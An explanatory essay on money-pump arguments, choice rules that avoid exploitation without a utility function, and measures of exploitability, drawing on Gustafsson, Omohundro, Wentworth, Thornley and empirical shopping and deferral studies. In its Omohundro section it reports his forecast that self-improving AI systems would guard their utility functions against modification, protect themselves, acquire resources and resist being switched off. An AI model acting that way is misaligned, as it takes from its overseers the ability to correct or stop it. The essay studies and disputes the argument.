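# Choice rules that block exploitation without a utility function

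## Money pumps, and the argument that exploitable agents will repair themselves

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent can be anything that acts on preferences, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. In AI safety, money pumps also support the forecast that a capable AI system that finds it can be exploited this way will turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer, an agent whose choices fit one numerical scale of value, with outcomes weighted by their probabilities. However, there are less drastic protections that leave the agent's preferences unchanged, and how well they work affects whether the forecast is right.

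### The dean and the three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money-pump example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A scholar in a dean's office has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). Two other contracts are on the desk, an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The scholar cares about both rank and pay, but rank decides when the salaries differ by only $500, so she prefers A to B and B to C. A and C differ by $1,000, which is enough for pay to decide, so she prefers C to A.

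The dean has heard about her preferences. For a $20 bribe, he swaps her A for C. For another $20, he swaps C for B, which carries more prestige for slightly less money. She then pays a third $20 to get A back, because it is more prestigious still. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. Her preferences have not changed, so the dean can offer her C again and repeat the three trades for another $60.

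The 1955 example may not have been meant to show exploitation. On Gustafsson's reading, it may have been meant only to illustrate that the scholar would regret any contract she picked, because she prefers another. The name "money pump" came ten years later, from Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

### Preferences, gaps and trees

The scholar prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the preferences are cyclic. Cyclic preferences don't always come from confusion. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. A committee can also have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. If one member ranks the options A,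 B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A souring of an option is a version that is slightly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as contract A with $20 missing, written A−. A sweetening is slightly better, such as contract A with a $20 bonus, written A+. The exploiter, meaning whoever makes the offers, profits through sourings. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers A to B does so by some margin, and so will still prefer A− to B if the souring is small enough.

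They also help distinguish two attitudes that look alike from the outside. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will choose the orange if a penny is added to it. If the person instead has a preferential gap between the two, they neither prefer one nor are indifferent, and adding the penny does not make them prefer the orange. Choices between very unlike things, such as a career in medicine and one in music, often feel like this, and a slightly higher salary in one career leaves the chooser just as torn.

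A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent will face, in order, and the outcome of each path. The dean's tree has three branching points. In Gustafsson's formal version, only the last swap costs anything, which makes the costs easier to track without changing the result.

| Offer | In hand | On offer | Outcome if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | A |
| Second | C | B | C |
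| Third | B | A− | B |

If she accepts all three offers she ends with A−, when refusing the first would have left her with A.

A weakness of the story is that each offer surprises the scholar, and losing money to someone who knows more doesn't show that one's preferences are faulty. In the strict version, therefore, the exploiter knows nothing that the agent doesn't, and the agent sees the whole decision tree before the first offer. An agent that looks ahead can then avoid this pump, but Gustafsson constructs others that work against it.

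A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences and its way of choosing require every step, and non-forcing if at least one step is only permitted. The simplest pump against a preferential gap is non-forcing. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and also between B and A−, a worse version of A. It is permitted to swap A for B and then B for A−, so it may end up with a worse version of what it had. But it is also permitted to stop at B, in which case the exploiter has only exchanged B for A and may be worse off.

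### What a utility function requires

Expected utility theory is the standard account of the preferences that are supposed to be safe from all this. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An agent satisfies the theory if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that it ranks prospect X at least as high as prospect Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

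where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X and the sum runs over all outcomes. The scholar has no such function. It would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

Four axioms together guarantee that the function exists, at least for prospects with finitely many outcomes:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so it has no preferential gaps.
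- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a lottery that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to a lottery that gives Y with the same probability and Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse.

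Cyclic preferences violate Transitivity, and they get most of the attention because the money pump is easy to see. Violations of Independence are probably more common among sensible people. For example, someone might prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million because she does not want to risk going home with nothing. When both options carry that risk, she goes by the size of the prize, and prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, her first preference requires u($1M) > ½ u($3M). Her second requires ⅓ u($3M) > ⅔ u($1M), which is the same as ½ u($3M) > u($1M), so no values of u satisfy both.

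If she judges each offer by itself, she will lose money too, whatever happens. She starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if an event with probability two-thirds occurs. She will pay $20 to swap it for a ticket that gives her a coin flip for $3 million if the same event occurs, because she prefers the resulting one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If the event does not occur, she gets nothing from either ticket and is down $20. If it does occur, she will pay another $20 to exchange the coin flip for a certain $1 million, which leaves her with what the first ticket would have paid, less $40.

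In his book, Gustafsson tries to defend all four axioms with pumps of this sort, using agents that look ahead. He concludes that the arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence are compelling, but that there is only something close to a money pump for Continuity.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro turned this into a prediction about machines. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes AI systems converge on one architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he predicted that such systems would guard their utility functions against modification, protect themselves and acquire resources. His stock example is a chess program that resists anyone who tries to switch it off because its utility function counts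 future wins. These predictions depend heavily on the step from being capable to having a utility function.

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from September 2007, Omohundro conceded that it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will obey any given list of axioms. He thought it much stronger to show that disobeying them harms the system. So he recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. The physical resources he had in mind are space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round the bay until the petrol runs out. Nobody collects what this agent loses, so cyclic preferences can waste resources even without an exploiter.

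The argument comes down to four premises:

1. An agent without a utility function is exploitable.
2. A self-improving agent will notice that it is exploitable.
3. Having noticed, it will want to remove the weakness.
4. The way to remove the weakness is to become an expected-utility maximizer.

These premises imply that self-improving agents will end up as expected-utility maximizers, whatever they were at the start. They repair themselves by changing their own preferences until those preferences fit a utility function.

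Omohundro supports premise 1 with the expected utility theorem, which he credits to von Neumann and to later work by Savage, Anscombe and Aumann. He takes it to show that an agent with none of the vulnerabilities that lead to losses must act as if it maximized expected utility.

Machines are supposed to differ from animals on premise 2. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution only corrects mistakes in situations that actually arise, and shiny bumpers haven't been common for long enough for it to correct this one. Omohundro argued that a system that can inspect its own design will consider situations it has never met and fix its weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

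Premise 3 follows from the usefulness of resources, since an agent can pursue almost any goal better with more of them. But Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) added a condition in a March 2008 talk, saying that such a system will have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". With this condition, the premise is that an agent repairs itself when the repair uses fewer resources than it saves.

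Omohundro evidently expected the repair to be easy. In a talk in November 2007, he said that storing preferences as a utility function takes few more resources than storing them in another form, and that a system which does so cannot have circular preferences, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle. This is his main support for premise 4. He also dealt briefly with Completeness, saying that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes and would then have to choose. This argument is too quick, because a person with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange also picks one when she has to, and she still has the gap afterwards.

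A later version of the argument doesn't rely on self-inspection. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits the idea to Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and summarizes it roughly as follows: unless an agent decides by maximizing expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss; sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable, because that would interfere with acting competently; so sophisticated systems are likely to behave as if they maximized expected utility. It no longer matters whether the system repairs itself or its makers do it beforehand. Premises 1 and 4 remain in substance. All four premises are open to dispute, and the dean's story already shows where the fourth is vulnerable.

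### Preferences and the rule that acts on them

The scholar's three rankings of pairs lead her to put $60 on the dean's desk only when combined with a choice rule, a procedure that turns preferences into choices. Hers is myopic choice, which means she judges each offer as if it were the only one she would ever get. When offered C for A, she compares C with A and pays. When offered B for C, she compares only those two. She never compares where the sequence ends with where it began, although she firmly prefers A to A−. None of her three rankings requires her to choose this way.

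Her rankings alone don't settle which contract she may choose if the dean offers her all three at once and tells her to take one. One natural rule permits an option only if she prefers no other available option to it. With cyclic preferences, this rule permits nothing, since each contract loses to another. Gustafsson considers a more lenient rule, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option only when some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. Applied to A, A−, B and C, this rule excludes only A−, because A beats both A− and B, the one option that A− beats. Her preferences are compatible with both rules and don't determine which one she follows.

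The Uncovered-Choice Rule does not protect her if she chooses naively. In what Gustafsson calls naive choice, the agent surveys all the available plans, picks one whose outcome is acceptable under the rule, and starts on it without asking whether she will stick to it. She may well plan to end with B, in which case she accepts the first two swaps and gets it. By the third offer, she can no longer have contract A for free, so nothing rules out A−. She prefers A− to B, so she pays, as the myopic scholar did.

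Other rules do better. If she refuses every swap, for example, she keeps contract A and all her money, though her preferences remain circular. A patch is a rule like this one, which blocks exploitation without changing the preferences.

Gustafsson would not accept a patch as a defence of cyclic preferences, and he does not have to, because he wants to establish what rationality requires. For that purpose, one possible situation in which the preferences force a loss is enough, however unlikely the situation and however small the loss. He therefore sets aside as irrelevant the reply that an agent with cyclic preferences might avoid exploitation in practice. That reply matters to Omohundro's argument, which is a forecast of what a system will do when it counts its resources. If a patch stops the losses, premise 3 gives the agent no reason to go further. If it stops most of them, the agent has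 to weigh the remaining losses against the drawbacks of repair, which include more than computing time. To fit a utility function, the scholar would have to give up at least one of her three rankings. If she dropped her preference for C over A, for example, she would turn down an extra $1,000 that she now thinks well worth the loss of rank.

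## How exploitable an agent is: measures of degree

An agent can weigh its remaining losses against the drawbacks of repair only if it has some idea of how large those losses are. The word "exploitable" covers both an agent that can lose $20 only once and an agent that can lose everything it owns, so it doesn't indicate the size of the loss. Forecasting self-repair requires estimating residual exploitability, the loss an exploiter can still impose once the agent follows a given choice rule.

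Exploitability can be measured in several ways, and an agent can do badly on one measure and well on the others. In the dean's scheme, the myopic scholar has to take every step, so the pump is forcing. Each lap costs her $60, and her preferences never lead her to stop, so only her savings limit her total loss. She loses money only if she meets a dean who takes bribes, knows her rankings and can offer the right contracts.

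### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

The non-forcing pump against a preferential gap, in which an agent may swap A for B and then B for A−, is what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. Its decision tree has two choices:

```
First choice
├── keep A
└── go on
    └── Second choice
        ├── take A−
        └── take B
```

At the second choice, A is no longer available, and the gap leaves the agent free to take either remaining option. So at the first choice, the agent can't predict which one it would take. It might end up with B, which it does not consider worse than A, so going on can seem acceptable.

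Gustafsson concedes that a non-forcing pump is a poor scheme for an exploiter, but he still counts this one against an agent that ends up with A−. If the series of choices was irrational, he argues, then at least one choice in it was, and he picks the first, since A was no longer available at the second. (An agent that remembers A could instead refuse A− at the second choice.)

Whether a pump is forcing doesn't determine how much the agent loses. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B that persists however much it has already paid, and it tosses a coin whenever it has a gap. An exploiter who charges $20 for every swap, from A to B and back again, can expect to collect $1,000 from a hundred offers, even though no single payment is forced. A forcing pump might take only a cent. Another agent with the same preferences might keep what it has whenever it has a gap, and so pay the first exploiter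 nothing.

### Losses relative to the stakes

The size of a loss also depends on how much the exploiter gets the agent to stake. Statisticians encountered this problem with betting prices. A set of prices is incoherent if someone can combine bets at those prices so that the person who posted them is certain to lose. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the criterion, classified prices only as coherent or incoherent. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed measuring the degree of incoherence as a rate.

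Their bookie posts a price p_i for a bet that pays X_i, and a gambler chooses the number of units α_i. The bookie's total gain is Y = Σ α_i (X_i − p_i). Her guaranteed loss G(Y) is the least she can lose in any state of the world, or zero if in some state she does not lose. Doubling every bet doubles G(Y) although the prices are the same, so Schervish and colleagues divide by the size of the bets:

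H(Y) = G(Y) / f(e₁, …, e_n).

Here e_i is the size of bet i, and f combines the sizes, for instance by adding them or taking the largest. The rate of incoherence is the highest H the gambler can reach by choosing the α_i.

In their example, the bookie will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if some event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.20 to get $1 and loses 20 cents. How incoherent that makes her depends on the divisor:

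| Size of the bets | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of both tickets | $2.00 | 10% |
| Face value of the larger ticket | $1.00 | 20% |
| The most the bookie could lose on each ticket, added up | $1.20 | 17% |
| The most the gambler could lose on each ticket, added up | $0.80 | 25% |

Some divisors give odd results. If bets are measured by the most the bookie could lose, then someone who pays $1.01 for a dollar bill and someone who pays $5 for it both score 100%, since each is certain to lose all they could lose. Measured by face value, they score 1% and 400%. Schervish and colleagues think the face-value measures may have better mathematical properties, but still use all the measures.

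They also applied the rate to ordinary scientific practice. A statistician might test whether a quantity is 0 or 1 and always accept a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting 0, however precise the measurement is. When the measurement's standard deviation is 1, that test is best for somebody who initially gives 0 a probability of about 76%. When it is 2, the probability is about 67%. An instrument's precision is no evidence about the quantity, so the two probabilities should match. Because they don't, trades between the two tests can impose a sure loss of up to 8.3% of the most the statistician could lose on them. People have worked this way for decades without losing money like this because nobody makes them bet on their choice of test.

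### The money pump index

Economists have a similar score for preferences over goods, which they can compute from shopping records. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, start from the idea that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper has revealed a preference for the first. If she later does the reverse at different prices, her revealed preferences run in a circle. For a cycle of purchases, with bundle x_k bought at prices p_k, the money pump index is

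MPI = Σ p_k · (x_k − x_{k+1}) / Σ p_k · x_k.

Both sums run over the whole cycle, and the first purchase follows the last.

Suppose two goods cost $2 and $1, and the shopper buys four of the first and two of the second, for $10. Next month the prices are $1 and $2, and she buys two of the first and four of the second, again for $10. Each month, the other month's bundle would have cost $8. The index is (2 + 2) / (10 + 10), or 20%. An exploiter with a small stock of both goods could sell her each bundle for $10 while buying the other for $8. After two months he would have his original stock and $4 of her money.

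Echenique and colleagues computed the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the food purchases into 26 four-week periods. At least one cycle appeared in the purchases of 396 households, and nearly all of these had a cycle of just two purchases. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213, and few households had a typical index above 10%. Smaller, older, poorer and less educated households scored higher. The averages cover only purchases that form cycles, so they don't mean a household could lose $12.80 every month.

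Even the 6% may overstate the inconsistency, because the recorded prices were shelf prices and some shoppers had used coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as large as the coupon discounts could account for the cycles, and found that they could account for all of them. They had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before about 5% of the cycles became too costly to explain. However, their test is lenient by construction, and Dunbar (2024), in *Preferences, Monetary Policy and Household Inflation*, objects that its model of errors allows true prices to be negative.

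Dunbar studied about 11,000 American households from 2001 to 2011, comparing each month's purchases with those of the month before. In an average month, 30 to 40% of the households had a positive money pump cost. He prefers to interpret this as the cost of changing one's preferences, which may have been consistent within each month but different from one month to the next. Echenique and colleagues had looked for seasonal changes in taste using ice cream, which people buy mostly in summer. The average index was 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring, the opposite of what seasonal tastes would predict, though tastes can also change for reasons unrelated to the season.

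### What the index misses

With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment on the article, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that the mean and median index are hard to compute for large datasets. They proposed using the largest and smallest index instead, which can be computed efficiently.

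Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, object to both the average and the maximum. In one of their examples, a shopper has four cycles, worth $2, $1, $2 and $1 to an exploiter, for an average of $1.50. A slight change in one purchase removes the two $1 cycles, which makes the shopper more consistent but raises the average to $2. In another example, the cycles are worth $4, $5 and $4. The maximum is $5, but an exploiter would make $8 by running the two $4 cycles together instead. Lanier and colleagues therefore measure what an exploiter could take with the best overall trading plan without losing money in any round. This measure is easy to compute and closer to what an agent facing a competent exploiter would want to know.

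They added the proviso because some money pumps don't reveal any fault in the agent's choices. For example, a shopper buys one unit each of two goods at $1 apiece, and later two units of each at $2 apiece. In each round, an exploiter sells her the bundle she chooses and buys the bundle she chooses in the other round, all at current prices. The exploiter loses $2 in the first round and makes $4 in the second. But the shopper may have bought more the second time because the goods are festive ones that people want more of at the holidays, whatever the price.

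An agent that can lose a lot may also need to change only a little, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to the size of the change. The economist Sydney Afriat's older index depends on how far the shopper's budgets must shrink before the cycle disappears. Echenique and colleagues constructed a case in which the two indices differ sharply. With one choice of numbers, a shopper spends 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. On the first two occasions the next bundle in the cycle would have cost the same 10 cents, and on the third it would have cost 1 cent. The money pump index is 99/120, or 82.5%. Yet the slightest reduction in the first budget makes the next bundle unaffordable and removes the cycle, so the violation is negligible on Afriat's index.

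### Bounded losses

A small loss per lap can still ruin an agent if the laps never end, so one might ask only that the total loss stay finite. This weaker demand is attractive when full coherence is out of reach, as it is for anyone who has to bet on mathematics. A coherent bettor would have to be certain of every theorem immediately, including those she has not had time to prove. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) suggested using rates of incoherence as a guide in such cases. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) had already taken a different approach, relaxing the standard of coherence itself.

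In the logical induction model, a reasoner posts daily prices for tickets that pay $1 if a given mathematical sentence is true. Traders buy and sell at those prices while a separate process keeps proving theorems. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days. The theorems proved by a given day leave some sentences undecided, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values that day. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over all days, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

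The criterion rules out only unlimited gain at limited risk. A trader who never risks more than $100 may therefore win $1,000 or even $1 million from the reasoner, as long as the winnings have some upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can satisfy the criterion, although theirs is far too slow to use.

The criterion applies to beliefs, but the same standard makes sense for preferences. A scholar who loses $60 to the dean once and never falls for it again would fail the strict test but pass the bounded one. If she pays him $60 every week, each loss is just as small, but the losses continue until she dies or runs out of money. The bounded standard is weak because it sets no specific limit on the total loss, and a guarantee of losing at most $1 billion doesn't protect an agent that has $1,000.

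### Expected loss

An agent deciding whether to do anything about its exploitability also has to consider how often anyone will try. A rough estimate is

expected loss = N × q × L,

where N is the number of encounters, q is the chance that the other party can and will exploit the agent, and L is the average loss when that happens. If the scholar deals with 50 officials in her career, one in 25 of them is like the dean, and each of those runs a single lap, she can expect to lose 50 × 0.04 × $60 = $120. If each runs ten laps, the figure is $1,200.

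The measures above bear mostly on L. The middle factor, q, is much harder to estimate. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, have the right goods to offer, and think the profit worth the trouble and the damage to his reputation. A non-forcing pump may also fail. Echenique and colleagues treat their exploiter as a fictional character and take no position on whether real ones drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market. The 6% in their data is money that someone could have extracted in principle, but there may have been nobody in those four stores to extract it. When the loss needs no exploiter, as with Omohundro's driver circling San Francisco Bay, q is 1.

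The factors can also change together. If the dean talks, other officials will learn what the scholar prefers and seek her out, which raises both N and q. An estimate based on earlier experience could then be far too low. An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from a rare ruinous one. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $120 million also has an expected cost of $120, but an agent that could not recover from such a loss has reason to guard against it even when saving $120 would not be worth the effort.

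## Refusing to trade

The surest protection against a ruinous series of trades is not to trade. An agent that turns down every offer never pays an exploiter anything, though it also passes up every good deal. Less drastic rules let some trades through. Here are four, roughly from the strictest to the most permissive:

1. Refuse every trade.
2. Accept at most k trades and refuse the rest.
3. Trade freely, but stop once the offers show a pattern of exploitation.
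4. Trade only for something strictly preferred to what one holds.

All four are patches. Suppose the scholar in the dean's office follows one of them and otherwise judges each offer by itself, as before.

| Rule | Contract she ends with | Paid to the dean |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | A | $0 |
| At most one trade | C | $20 |
| At most two trades | B | $40 |
| At most three trades | A | $60 |
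| Stop when offered something she has already held | B | $40 |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | A after each lap | $60 a lap, without limit |

### Caps and patterns

With a cap of k trades, the scholar can pay the dean at most k × $20, and she knows this limit in advance. But a tighter cap isn't always better. With a cap of one, she pays $20 for a contract she prefers to her old one. With a cap of two, she pays $40 and ends with B, which she likes less than A. She would pay another $20 to get A back, so by her own preferences a cap of three is better than a cap of two.

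A cap also limits the number of trades but not how much she pays in each. If the dean knew she would accept only one trade, he could charge much more than $20 for a $1,000 raise. And unless she saves her k trades for important offers, she may use them up on minor ones and have to refuse a much better offer later.

The third rule comes from Frederic Schick's *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* quotes his advice that someone who notices the pump can "refuse to pay for any further deals". It is hard to decide what counts as noticing. The dean's first two offers look like ordinary business. Only the third reveals the pump, because he is selling the scholar a contract she has already held, and if she refuses it she is left with B. She would do better to buy A back and then stop, which costs her $60 once. A longer circle of preferences would delay the repeated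 offer that reveals the pump. If the circle had ten contracts, she would pay nine times before the dean offered her the first one again.

Gustafsson would object to the refusal itself. He holds that only the options still open should guide a choice, and at the third offer the scholar prefers A, even at $20, to B. Schick could have replied with his own suggestion that someone might prefer B to "A−, when I could have kept A". Gustafsson answers that if agents may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, any series of choices can pass as rational. In any case, a scholar who cares in this way about how she came by a contract has different preferences from the one in the dean's office, and those preferences would protect her without a patch.

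### Trading only for something better

The strict-preference rule does not protect the scholar from the dean. She strictly prefers each contract he offers to the one she holds, even after paying $20, so she accepts every time. The rule also does not protect the gambler with the $1 million and $3 million tickets, since she strictly prefers each ticket she pays for.

Refusing to trade protects agents with preferential gaps from exploitation. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it keeps A. If it had started with B, it would have refused A− for the same reason.

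This protection extends to longer series of trades. Suppose an agent starts with X₀ and ends with Xₙ after n trades. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", the rule guarantees that

Xₙ ≻ Xₙ₋₁ ≻ … ≻ X₀.

If Xₙ were a souring of X₀, the agent would also prefer X₀ to Xₙ, and its preferences would be cyclic. So an agent without cyclic preferences can't trade its way to a worse version of what it started with, however many gaps it has. It doesn't need to look ahead or remember earlier offers.

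John Wentworth, who writes on AI safety, discussed this policy in his essay *Why Subagents?*. He recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* that he had wondered what utility function financial markets maximize, since nobody can easily exploit them. He argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders can't be exploited, even though the market itself doesn't maximize a utility function. The market has incomplete preferences, and where it ends up depends on where it started.

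A committee that acts only when all its members agree behaves similarly. The dean could exploit the three-member committee because its majority votes run in a circle. If every swap needs a unanimous vote, the committee refuses all his offers, since each swap would make at least one member worse off. Its preferences are now incomplete instead of cyclic, so it still has no utility function.

The economist Truman Bewley had proposed a similar rule for people who can't settle on exact probabilities. Such a person may consider a range of probabilities reasonable, and prefers one prospect to another only if it is better under every probability in that range. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that she keeps her current position unless she prefers the alternative in this sense. For example, someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60% may refuse to bet on rain at even odds and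 also refuse to bet against it.

### What the agent misses

The rule's weakness shows when the worse version of A is replaced with a better one:

```
First choice
├── keep A
└── swap A for B
    └── Second choice
        ├── keep B
        └── swap B for A+
```

The agent prefers A+ to A, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. At the first choice, it keeps A because it doesn't strictly prefer B. It ends with A, although it could have swapped A for B and then B for A+.

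The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised this objection to Wentworth's policy. He grants that the policy protects an agent in the Single-Souring Money Pump, but points out that in the single-sweetening tree the agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning another available plan leads to something it prefers. Looking ahead wouldn't solve the problem if the agent kept the rule. Even if it made the first swap and got B, it would then refuse A+, because it doesn't strictly prefer A+ to B.

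B is often money. A homeowner may be unable to say whether she would rather have her house or $400,000. If she sells only when she strictly prefers the money, she can't sell her house for $400,000 and buy a slightly better one across the street at the same price. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither because he couldn't decide between them. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

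Missing a gain is different from being exploited. The agent that keeps A has paid nobody. Gustafsson also treats giving an exploiter something for nothing as a separate worry from choosing a series of steps with a less preferred result. Omohundro's argument makes the difference smaller. If a self-improving agent removes its weaknesses because resources are useful, it has a similar reason to stop passing up resources. Thornley notes, however, that an agent unaware of the second swap is like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. It won't change its preferences because of a gain it never knew about.

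Refusing every offer gives up much more. Suppose again that one official in 25 is like the dean and takes $60 from the scholar. Refusing all offers saves her an average of 0.04 × $60 = $2.40 per official. If the honest officials each make her an offer worth G, refusing also costs her an average of 0.96 × G. The two amounts are equal when G is $2.50, so refusing everything is a poor policy unless honest offers are nearly worthless or the exploiters take far more. If each dishonest official could take $6,000, honest offers would have to be worth more than $250 on average for trading to be the better policy.

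### Bets that nobody can decline

Philosophers have had a similar debate about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. For example, a bookie who buys $1 tickets for and against the same event at 60 cents each spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens. If her prices express her degrees of belief, those beliefs also violate the axioms of probability. One axiom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* requires the probabilities of two incompatible statements to add up to the probability that one or the other is true. The event is certain either to happen or not to happen, so her two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

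She can avoid the loss by refusing to trade, or by buying the first ticket and refusing the second. Brad Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* discusses a related objection, found in Henry Kyburg and in Schick, that someone may value a package of bets differently from the sum of its parts. Armendt nonetheless thinks the Dutch book argument has more value than most of its critics allow. Its defenders often say that the sure loss is a symptom of inconsistent opinions, which a person still has after she stops betting, and that the argument was never meant as advice about bookmakers. The inconsistency may be enough to call her irrational, but it gives her no financial reason to change her opinions if she can avoid every bet at no cost.

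An agent usually can't avoid betting by refusing to trade, because refusing also has uncertain results. Frank Ramsey, who helped originate the exploitation argument, observed that people who go to the station are betting that a train will run. Staying at home is also a bet, which they lose if the train runs and they miss an appointment. A farmer has to either plant something or leave the field empty, and the weather affects how well either choice turns out. Someone who keeps her savings in a drawer has declined every investment, but at 3% inflation the money loses about 45% of its purchasing power in twenty years.

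Refusing every trade can even make an agent exploitable. Suppose the dean charges the scholar $20 a month for holding contract A, but offers to exchange it for an identical contract without the fee. If she refuses every trade, she keeps paying $20 a month for something she could have for free. Under the strict-preference rule, she would accept the exchange. Refusing trades also doesn't help Omohundro's driver, who circles San Francisco Bay without anyone making him an offer and needs a limit on how often he moves.

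Dougherty makes a related point about the reply that an agent with cyclic preferences can simply refuse the first trade. The reply assumes that refusing lets the agent keep what it has. Wlodek Rabinowicz had already removed that assurance by letting the exploiter repeat a refused offer. In Dougherty's own "deluxe" version, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and owns a pint of each. An ice-cream seller offers her three swaps:

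- strawberry for her vanilla, for a small fee
- chocolate for her strawberry
- vanilla for her chocolate

If she accepts all three swaps, she again has one pint of each flavour, but less money. If she refuses the first, the seller still offers the other two. Whatever she does about those, accepting the first gets her a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla, which she prefers even after the fee. The same is true of the second and third swaps, so she has a reason to accept each one whatever she decides about the others. Dougherty assumes that her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much ice cream she has, and concedes that his argument fails against someone whose preferences become consistent once she owns two pints.

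He also assumes that Jones decides each swap separately and solely by her preferences. If she instead refuses every trade as a matter of policy, she keeps her ice cream and her money. But she has to turn down three swaps she wants, and only the policy stops her from accepting them. The scholar would be in the same position each time the dean named a contract she preferred to her own.

### Paying to put off a choice

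People often try to put off hard choices, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether this makes their other choices more consistent. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018, they showed students menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths, such as a familiar brand or a wireless connection. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now".

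At the end, a computer drew one menu for each student, who then had to choose a headset from it. One student in four received the chosen headset and £7 or £8, minus any charges. The charge for having deferred on that menu was £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. The charge for switching from an earlier choice was £4 or £6. Because only winners paid charges, and only on the menu drawn, deferring once cost less than a penny on average.

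The analysis covered 282 students. Of the 128 who had to choose every time, 57% made choices that fitted a single ranking of the headsets. Of the 154 who could defer, 71% made choices that fitted a single ranking, counting only the menus where they made a choice. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are pooled, but not in either one alone.

Much of the gap may arise because the students who could defer made fewer choices and so had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. The corrected scores were 0.570 for the group that had to choose and 0.609 for the group that could defer, a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 14. The students who had to choose also became more consistent with practice, and leaving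 out the first five menus reduced the uncorrected gap to 8 points.

The effect was concentrated among students who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. In the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent when they had to choose every time, compared with 78% when they could defer. In the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. One would expect this pattern if some students had preferential gaps and contradicted themselves when they had to choose across them. Only about a third of the students who could defer ever did. More than 80% of those who deferred were better described by a model in which a person chooses only when one option beats all the others than by a model with a complete ranking.

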